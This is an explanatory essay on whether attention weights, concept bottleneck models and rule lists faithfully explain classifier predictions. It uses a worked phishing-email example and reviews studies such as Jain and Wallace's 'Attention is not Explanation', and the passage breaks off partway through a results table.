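# Concept-based and rule-based classifiers compared with attention as explanations

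## What it takes to check a classifier's explanation

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate" for an email, or a species for a photograph of a bird. Programmers usually build one by giving a learning algorithm correctly labeled examples. The algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. A neural network, the usual choice for text and images, can have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why it labeled a particular email fraudulent. An explanation is whatever a person receives, besides the label, as an answer to why the classifier chose that label.

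Suppose someone receives an email saying that their account closes today and asking them to open an attachment, and a classifier labels the email fraudulent. The explanation they see depends on how the developers built the classifier.

A classifier's explanation may be a set of attention weights. Many networks for text compute a weighted average over the words of the input, and the attention weights are the non-negative numbers, summing to one, that set how much each word counts in that average. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes a phishing detector that uses attention and has 4.5 million parameters, small enough to filter mail in real time without special hardware. Software can turn such weights into an explanation by shading the heavily weighted words. In an email, the reader might see "today"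 and "attachment" shaded.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether each of several concepts is present, then computes the label from those estimates. A concept is a property that people can name and judge present or absent. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a model that classifies emails using six concepts. The example uses three of them, lightly renamed.

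| Concept | What a person looks for | Label it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure (T) | Deadlines, or stress on acting fast | Fraudulent |
| Attachment request (A) | Encouragement to open or download a file | Fraudulent |
| Routine operational tone (O) | An informational, procedural or technical style | Legitimate |

Explicit rules put the connection between concepts and label into words: if an email has T and A, then it is fraudulent.

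### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Any of these explanations can look right and still be false of the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation states what produced the model's output, from plausibility, the degree to which it looks right to a person. Its simplest example of the difference is a classifier with a second program attached, which developers have trained on explanations written by people. The second program produces sentences that people find convincing, but nothing ties those sentences to what the classifier computed. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome if a judge reads it next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's reasoning.

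A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by how strongly a small change in it would change the output. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits with randomly assigned labels. The network could do no better than guess, yet many saliency methods produced sensible-looking maps for it, much like those for a properly trained network. Some numerical comparisons showed a difference between the two sets of maps, but a person checking by eye could miss it.

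Making explanations more plausible does not reliably make them more faithful. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), some training methods improved plausibility more consistently than they improved measured fidelity. Another method made the model more robust against misleading shortcuts, but its fidelity score fell.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Two common tests are sufficiency, which checks whether the prediction stays the same when only the words picked out by the explanation are kept, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether it changes when those words are deleted. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose that either the deadline or the attachment would be enough for the classifier to label the email fraudulent,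 and that the explanation picks out only the attachment. The explanation passes the sufficiency test because the attachment alone is enough for the label, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the deadline is still enough when the attachment is deleted. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on whether "because of the attachment" means that the attachment was enough or that it was needed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who applies a test has to justify that choice for the setting. The choice matters in lending, for example, because US creditors who refuse a loan must by law give the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision. Validating faithfulness remains an open problem for language models too, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because every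 available measure is a proxy with its own assumptions.

Simulatability is how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sets a stricter standard, under which a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured the looser version with two tests. In the forward test, people predict the output for a new input. In the counterfactual test, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output after an edit, such as whether the classifier still outputs "fraudulent" if the sender drops the deadline. The model got half of the test items wrong, so people could not succeed just by knowing the right answer. Across 32 students and five explanation methods, clear improvements were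 rare. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them in the counterfactual test, which suggests that people are poor judges of whether an explanation has taught them anything about the model.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

Developers can make a classifier explainable in two ways. They can train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate procedure to describe what it does, or they can restrict the model's form from the start so that a person can read its computation. Rule lists and concept bottlenecks are intended to follow the second approach. Attention does not fit neatly into either. Some researchers considered it inherently interpretable because the network uses the attention weights in its own computation. But the layers before and after the weights remain unreadable, and in practice people consult the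 weights after the prediction, as they would a saliency map.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She argues that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, and that any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the person relying on it does not know which cases those are.

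Matching a classifier's outputs is not enough to show that an explanation is correct, because two models can produce the same outputs from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS quite possibly does not depend on race, except insofar as race correlates with age and criminal history. As she argues, the dispute is hard to settle because the tool is secret.

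Rudin's alternative to COMPAS predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. If each of that many entries had a 1% chance of being mistyped, more than half of the questionnaires would contain at least one mistake. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

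Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation produced after the fact is an approximation and must fail somewhere. They infer that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, for which inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They also warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested, and they use attention as a cautionary example. Lipton adds that the type of model does not guarantee interpretability, since a person may find a long rule list harder to follow than a compact neural network.

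The standard objection to Rudin is that restricting a model's form can exclude the most accurate predictor, and that where errors can kill, a readable model that errs more often is a poor choice. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is *necessary*. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about the same when the data come as a table with meaningful columns. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team repair the data, which improved performance far more.

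Recent results mostly support her view for tabular data. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents a predictor that fits a readable linear formula to each case. Over 386 evaluations, the predictor trailed a leading black box by 1.1 percentage points, and it beat CatBoost, a widely used black box built from many decision trees, in 266 of them. But a large neural network selects the past cases that the formula is fitted to, and the formula does not show how the network selects them.

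Readable rules can also reduce performance more on some cases than on others. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating donor kidneys in which readable rules settled 93.5% of cases. Its accuracy was 0.014 lower than a black box's and its average decision cost was 9.1% higher, with about two thirds of the extra cost coming from a difficult 14.2% of the kidneys. Whether that refutes Rudin depends on whether somebody could have found better rules. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) attributes the trade-off to how people design models, but finding the right design may take some searching. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable classification methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. A seller who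 had to prove that no readable model does as well would need to try many models.

Rudin's argument has limited reach for emails because an email is not a table with meaningful columns, such as one that records time pressure. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), readable models were long too limited for complex language tasks, but newer sparse and modular designs are closing the gap. A concept classifier makes up for the missing columns by having a neural network fill in T, A and O. The step from columns to label is then readable, but the step from email to columns is as opaque as in any other neural network.

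### Three questions for the person who checks

Checking a model's reasoning means reasoning about the same input oneself and comparing the results. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. A person can either let the model compute its output and translate that output into human terms, or translate the input into human terms and work out the answer themselves. If both routes give the same answer for every input, the model is interpretable to that person. If they agree for only some inputs, it is partly interpretable, so interpretability comes in degrees and varies with the user. Checking every input is infeasible for raw data, since there are about 10^30 possible ten-by-ten images of black or white pixels, but three concepts, each present or absent, have only eight combinations, and a person can check them all.

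Agreement on the answer can still be luck, so it helps to split the check into three questions.

1. Is the stated evidence present?
2. Does the stated step from evidence to label follow?
3. Did the model in fact use that step?

The person answers the question about evidence by looking at the input. For the email, T and A are easy because it contains a deadline and a request to open a file. O is a matter of judgement, since a notice about an account may be routine office prose or an imitation of it. Two of the researchers on the Bogani study independently marked its emails for the six concepts and initially agreed on 74% of the judgements, compared with 90% for visual features of birds. When people disagree that often, a mismatch between a person's judgement and the model's score does not show that the model is wrong.

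To judge whether a classifier's step from evidence to label follows, readers need the step to be stated so they can compare it with what they know about the world. They can object to the rule "if T and A, then fraudulent" because a payroll office may well send round a form that is due today. Shaded words give them much less to object to. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two attention maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps look essentially the same. Similarly, a shaded "today" fits both a fraudulent email and an ordinary reminder. A readable step can still be bad, but readers can then see the problem. Lipton cites a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a doctor who saw the step would know not to send asthma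 patients home because of it.

Answering the question about use requires experiments on the model or knowledge of how its developers built it; reading the email is not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. The construction of a concept or rule classifier can guarantee that the label came from the displayed concepts by the displayed step, provided no other information reaches the label, but it cannot guarantee that the score for T came from the deadline. Readers do not notice a plausible but unfaithful explanation because it passes the first two questions and fails only the question about use.

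A person could answer yes three times and still have the wrong label, because reasons that look sound can lead to a false conclusion. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions on single cases, and that an explanation helps when it lets the person verify the answer, as a path drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a way out. In the five studies the paper lists whose explanations allowed this, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Highlighted words and feature weights gave no clear benefit of that sort. The paper grants that faithful explanations may be useful for finding faults in a model or predicting where it will fail. In the email, T and A are reasons to suspect fraud but do not prove it, and a reader who wants to know whether the account really closes today would do better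 to telephone the bank.

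## How attention weights are computed and what they omit

A classifier with a single layer of attention is the simplest case, and the calculation behind its shaded words is short enough to do by hand. Jain and Wallace (2019) describe the standard design in *Attention is not Explanation*, and they trained it on film reviews, news articles and hospital records, among other texts. Developers still use it. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) applies it to reviews of computer games and reports that the attention step makes the model easier to interpret.

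### From words to a label

The network first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. An encoder then turns these vectors into one hidden state per position, written h_t for position t. Some encoders process each word separately, while recurrent ones go through the text in order, often in both directions, and update a running state at every word.

The network then gives each position a score. A common choice is the dot product of h_t with a query vector, divided by a scaling factor. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. In a simple classifier the query is the same for every text, like a standing request for the most informative word. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

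α_t = exp(score_t) / Σ_j exp(score_j)

The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to one. With these weights the network averages the hidden states into a single vector for the whole text:

h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t

Finally, it takes the dot product of h_α with another learned vector, θ, and converts the result to a probability:

P(fraudulent) = σ(θ·h_α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

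The number θ·h_α is the logit. A positive logit gives a probability above one half, and a negative logit gives one below. Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the logit splits exactly into one term per position:

θ·h_α = Σ_t α_t (θ·h_t)

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, call θ·h_t the polarity score of position t. The attention weight α_t sets how much the position counts in the average, while the polarity score determines which label it favors and how strongly. A heatmap, which shades text by attention weight, shows only α_t.

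### One heatmap, two labels

Suppose the phishing classifier spreads its attention over three words of the email, and a second classifier is identical except that every number in θ has the opposite sign.

| Word | Attention weight | Polarity score, first classifier | Contribution | Polarity score, second classifier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| today | 0.6 | +2 | +1.2 | −2 | −1.2 |
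| attachment | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| account | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| **Logit** | | | **+1.4** | | **−1.4** |
| **Probability of fraud** | | | **0.80** | | **0.20** |

The two classifiers produce identical heatmaps because θ isn't used to compute the attention weights. A person who sees "today" shaded will probably assume that the deadline made the email look fraudulent. This is true of the first classifier, but in the second the deadline made the email look less fraudulent. With more than two labels, the network has a separate θ for each label but only one set of attention weights, so the heatmap is the same whichever label it chooses.

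A weight can also be large where the polarity score is zero, in which case the position adds nothing to the logit. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point this out for a one-layer version of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They derived formulas for two other kinds of explanation for that network. Gradient-based explanations measure how the output responds to a small change in the input. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs. Both derived formulas include the output layer, which an attention heatmap leaves out. In one of their examples, a review containing the words "popular" and "questionable", the attention weights rank "popular" highest, unlike every other method they tried. All the methods mark "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one of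 the gradient methods show that it counted against a positive label.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the missing sign would mislead someone. They removed the most heavily weighted part of each input and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell. Confidence rose instead in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about photographs. One review that the model labeled negative contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the attention weights could not show that the two phrases pushed the prediction in opposite directions. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. This is expected in the one-layer classifier, because the gradient of the logit with respect to α_t is the polarity score, and the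 product is the contribution in the table. The percentages are approximate because removing part of an input can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, although Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing it.

The weights are still somewhat related to polarity, though. Sun and Lu analyzed how training changes both quantities in a classifier without an encoder. Words that occur mostly with one label tend to acquire large attention scores, and therefore large weights, if the scaling factor is suitable. If it is too large, the words typical of one label can end up with high scores and those typical of the other with low ones. Heatmaps would then show mostly the evidence for one label. Sun and Lu also recommend looking at the scores before the softmax, because a weight depends on what else the text contains. For example, "today" can have a weight of 0.6 in a short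 email and 0.1 in a long one with the same score.

For a one-layer classifier, displaying the contributions would be easy and exact, and better than a heatmap of weights. People would still need to read the display carefully, because a positive contribution does not mean that the email would look less fraudulent without the word. Suppose the sender drops the word "attachment", which contributed +0.3 in the first classifier, and the other hidden states stay as they were. The remaining weights grow to about 0.86 and 0.14, so that they again sum to one, and the logit rises to 1.57. It rises because the polarity score of "attachment" was +1, below the average of 1.4, and removing a below-average word raises the average. Lopardo and colleagues' gradient formula contains the same comparison between a word and the average.

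Attention weights also omit logical structure. An example is the rule "if A and not O, then fraudulent", where A is a request to open an attachment and O is a routine operational tone. The weights cannot show that the absence of O counted toward the label. A weight near zero means that a position counts for little in the average, and an email with no routine phrasing has no such words to highlight. If an email has both the request and the routine phrasing, highlighting both fits "A and O", "A or O" and "A in spite of O" equally well. A network can still behave as if it followed the rule if its encoder computes the combination and stores the result in the hidden states.

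### Positions are not words

The example so far has treated h_t as representing only the word at position t, which is right for an encoder that processes each word separately. With a recurrent encoder, h_t also depends on the surrounding text. In "you need not do anything today", the hidden state at "today" can reflect "need not". Its polarity score may then be negative, whereas in "act today" it would be positive, but the heatmap shades "today" in both cases.

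In each layer, a transformer computes a query vector for every position and compares it with the key vector at every position. The softmax of these comparisons gives the attention weights. The layer uses them to take a weighted average of value vectors, then adds the result to the position's existing vector. After one layer, the vector at a word such as "today" already contains information from other words, so the next layer combines vectors that are already mixtures.

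In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position in BERT, a 12-layer transformer. A word's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. Most of the added context came from nearby words. Despite this mixing, a linear transformation of the final vector could identify the original word 93% of the time, because a vector can retain enough of a word to distinguish it from the others in the sentence even when most of the vector's content comes from other words. A shaded position in a heatmap therefore usually still contains information about the shaded word, but the model may have used that position for information from neighboring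 words.

The same paper proves that attention weights need not be unique. In the email example, weights of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 also give the first classifier a logit of 1.4. The proof covers a stronger case, in which the whole output vector stays the same, not just the logit. This happens when the number of positions in a text exceeds the dimension of the vectors being averaged (64 in BERT) by at least two. Some of those vectors are then combinations of others, and weight can move among them without changing the output. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out. The remainder, which they call effective attention, can include negative numbers and resembles the raw weights less as texts get longer. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof largely ignores a constraint on the weights,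 which the network has to compute from keys of limited size. The paper presents modified transformers whose weights are closer to unique, with no loss of performance on text classification.

Each transformer layer also has several attention heads, which compute separate weights in parallel. The common version of BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. For an email of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), that makes 144 tables of 100 by 100 weights, or 1.44 million numbers. Showing them in one heatmap requires choosing how to combine them. Lopardo and colleagues warn that taking the average over heads and taking the maximum can give very different results. Suppose one head gives "today" 0.7 and "attachment" 0.3, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.5 and the rest to other words. The average is 0.4 for both words, but the maximum is 0.7 for "today" and 0.5 for "attachment". If the first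 head has hardly any influence on the label, both methods overrate "today".

Attention heads often differ in influence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of experiments that remove heads, reports that most of BERT's heads contributed little to its performance, and that those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Removing heads one at a time can understate their importance, because two heads that do the same job will each look dispensable.

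### Repairs and what they leave out

One of several proposed ways to get more out of attention weights is to account for the size of the vector each weight multiplies. A head adds up vectors of the form αf(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the transformed vector from one position, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length, or norm, of αf(x). Earlier work on BERT had found very large weights on punctuation and on the markers that separate passages of text, but the vectors at those positions were short and their contributions generally small. Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones in BERT, while the weights are almost unrelated to how common a word is.

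However, a vector's length has no sign. In the email example, norms would replace the weights with 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which is closer to what matters, but the two classifiers would still look the same. Liu and colleagues found that weighting by norm did about as badly on their test as the raw weights. A norm also measures the whole vector, including any part that θ ignores, so a long vector may not affect the label at all.

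Attention rollout deals with the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the weights back from the last layer to the input words. They first average the weights over heads. Then, because each position adds the head's output to what it already held, they mix the weight matrix W half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for a position keeping its own content:

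A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices across all layers gives each word's share. Suppose that in layer 2 the position used for the final decision gives "today" a weight of 0.6, and that in layer 1 "today" gives "not" a weight of 0.4. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, so this path adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the share of "not". The full share of "not" is the sum over all such paths.

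Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by the effect on the prediction, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller for a ready-made sentiment classifier, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema call for caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

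The equal split between W and I is one of those assumptions, and it is very inaccurate for BERT. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended their norms to cover the content a position keeps and the rescaling that follows. They then calculated how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions in each attention step. The average share was 97% using raw attention weights, 49% using rollout's formula and 19% using the extended norms. Their analysis leaves out the feed-forward networks, which process each position's vector after every attention step.

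Rollout uses only attention weights, so it also can't show whether an input counts for or against a prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses rollout for image classifiers, notes that the result is the same whichever label scores highest. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on earlier positions, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this makes rollout favor the beginning of the text unless corrected. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and found that it did much worse than the paper's own method at picking out the relevant parts of images and passages. Rollout also concentrated attention on the last two patches of each image.

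*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes value zeroing, which does not rely on the attention weights. The method sets one position's value vector to zero and measures how much the direction of another position's vector changes. It did better than its rivals in three kinds of test, although the paper acknowledges that nobody has a true record of what happens inside the model to compare it with. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applies the method to models that generate text as well. The measurement shows that a word mattered for a vector inside the network, but not which label the change favored.

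*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to recovering what the heatmap omits. It shows that an attention head does two separable things. The query and key parameters determine which positions get the weight, and the value and output parameters determine how the content of those positions changes the output. This is the same division as between α_t and θ·h_t, worked out for transformers. In a model with one layer of attention and no feed-forward networks, a word's effect on the output at a given weight depends only on that word, so multiplying out the parameters gives a table of how each possible input word raises or lowers each possible output.

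Such a table does have signs, but it is impractical to show to a person checking an email. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, it has 900 million entries per head. The effects also separate cleanly by word only in the first layer, because later heads work on the output of earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and left out feed-forward networks, which they had found much harder to analyze. GPT-3, the large model they give for comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with feed-forward networks.

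### Weight that collects on uninformative tokens

Because a head's attention weights must sum to one, they can't all be near zero even when nothing in the text is relevant. Earlier researchers suggested that this explains the large weights on BERT's separator tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at those tokens are short, which supports the idea, since a separator can receive nearly all of a head's weight and still contribute almost nothing to its output.

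Language models that generate text similarly give a disproportionate share of attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Researchers call this an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026) observed it in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* while measuring how attention declines with distance. In a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, a token 80 places back received on average 90% less attention than one five places back. At a distance of exactly 100, where their sampling happened to reach the start of the text, average attention was 3.7 times the level at five places. If a model like this classified the email, a heatmap of its raw weights might shade "Dear" more heavily than "today".

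Dangal and Shakya also tested whether extra attention makes a token matter more. They changed the attention formula to favor articles, prepositions and punctuation, and confirmed that these tokens then received 16% to 24% more attention. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model. In OPT, gains and losses roughly canceled out, and the larger LLaMA model's predictions showed some signs of getting worse. Yet at 16 of the 21 distances tested, replacing prepositions hurt OPT's predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what the model has stored at their positions, and that the amount of attention they receive is a poor guide to that contribution. They confirmed the increase in attention only at short range, however, while the predictions they tested depended on tokens 40 to 90 places back.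 They also ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds, and the largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

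## Tests of whether attention weights explain predictions

A heatmap that doesn't show whether each word counted for or against the label could still be useful if the darkest words mattered most. Researchers can test this by comparing the weights with other measures of importance, or by changing part of the model and checking how the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace did both in 2019, when papers routinely presented heatmaps as explanations, and concluded that attention weights largely fail these tests. Other researchers disputed what the tests had proved, and the dispute shaped how researchers test attention now.

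### Comparing and swapping the weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their tasks included judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models had a recurrent encoder, so each hidden state could depend on the whole text. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained models with an "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately.

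They measured a word's importance by the gradient of the output with respect to that word, with the attention weights held fixed, and also by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared each of these rankings with the ranking by attention using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. A τ of 0.4 means that the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

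For text classification with a recurrent encoder, the average correlation between attention and gradients was mostly between 0.35 and 0.47. For the hockey and baseball posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, it was only 0.08 for one label and 0.13 for the other. With the averaging encoder, the correlations on the same classification tasks were between 0.65 and 0.81. For recurrent encoders, the correlations between attention and the effect of deleting words were similar to those with gradients, ranging from 0.05 to 0.44.

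Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletions measure a word's true importance. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, and this noise lowers τ. But the noise should lower the agreement between gradients and deletions just as much, and on average those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2. The averaging encoder's higher scores are also evidence against noise as the explanation. Attention may still agree with the other measures about the few most important words and disagree only about the rest.

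Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while leaving the hidden states alone. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small, even when one word originally had most of the weight. For example, one model gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the word "waste" stood out in the attention heatmap. Shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006.

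For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The search often came close to that maximum. In the film review, it found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. The clearest exception was patients the model had labeled diabetic. A few words in their records are strong evidence of diabetes, and moving weight away from those words changed the prediction.

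The formula for a one-layer classifier shows how such swaps are possible. Suppose a recurrent encoder has spread the evidence of fraud so evenly through the email that "today", "attachment" and "account" all have a polarity score of 1.4. Any weighted average of these scores is 1.4, so the attention weights do not affect the label. Swaps are also easier when the prediction is confident, because a probability of 0.998 corresponds to a logit of about 6.2, which can fall to 4.4 before the probability changes by 0.01.

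### Erasing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by their effect on the decision. This test is less demanding because it ignores how the encoder transformed the words. Their networks classified questions by topic and predicted reviewers' ratings, with five or ten possible labels. To test a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and recomputed the output.

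In the email, "today", "attachment" and "account" have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and polarity scores of +2, +1 and −1. Erasing "today" raises the weight on "attachment" to 0.75 and on "account" to 0.25. The logit falls from 1.4 to 0.5, so the label is still "fraudulent". Erasing "attachment" as well leaves only "account", which lowers the logit to −1 and flips the label.

Erasing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, which counts in favor of attention, but the difference was often tiny. In the networks that attended to whole sentences and had recurrent encoders, neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, although the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. Some of these unchanged decisions don't count against attention, because a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which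 is enough to identify the topic.

Serrano and Smith therefore erased hidden states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. This fits the arithmetic of the one-layer classifier, where the gradient reflects the polarity score that a heatmap leaves out. Serrano and Smith do not claim that the gradient ranking is the best possible, because finding any ranking that changes the decision with a smaller set of states is enough to show that the attention ranking has not put the decisive ones first.

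The results depended heavily on the type of encoder. In several networks with recurrent encoders, the decision did not change until nearly all the states had been removed. Decisions flipped much earlier when the encoder mixed only neighboring words, and earlier still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace had seen the same pattern with their averaging encoder. Both results suggest that recurrent encoders copy the evidence from a few informative words into many hidden states, so that no single state matters much.

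### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and deletions convincing but objected to the experiments with swapped weights. They argued that attention weights cannot be treated as separate from the model, because a trained component computes them and the rest of the network has adapted to that component. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from that component and chose new ones separately for each text. Since no model produced the new weights, they are not evidence that a model could make the same predictions while attending to other words. The search for new weights also had few constraints, as the average film review had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

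Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. If the deadline and the attachment request are each enough for the label "fraudulent", one heatmap can highlight the deadline and another the attachment request, and both can be right. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this point and replied that the model should then highlight both. The defense is weaker for the film review, because few people would accept "was" as a reason to call a review negative. If the prediction stays the same when the weight moves from "waste" to "was", this is more likely because the encoder has already put the evidence in both hidden states.

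Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using recurrent models and six of the classification datasets. They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every position the same weight and comparing F1 scores. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but by less than 0.01 for the two news tasks and a set of short film-review sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news tasks, arguing that attention cannot explain predictions that do not need it.

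One of the tasks they dropped was hockey versus baseball, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations. Those correlations are weak evidence about models that depend on attention. But unneeded attention cannot fully explain the weak correlations, because the other news task needed attention just as little and its correlations of 0.42 and 0.35 were typical.

Next they retrained the model from eight different random starting points, or seeds, to see how much the weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights varied little for the short review sentences, but they varied so much for patients without diabetes that the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found are less surprising. Models trained from different seeds may actually use different words, so each heatmap could still be true of its own model. But a doctor should not treat one of these heatmaps as a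 stable fact about which words rule out diabetes.

The third test checked whether the weights contain useful information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately. They tried it with equal weights, weights it learned itself, weights taken from the trained recurrent model, and adversarial weights taken from a model trained to attend differently. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores.

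| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
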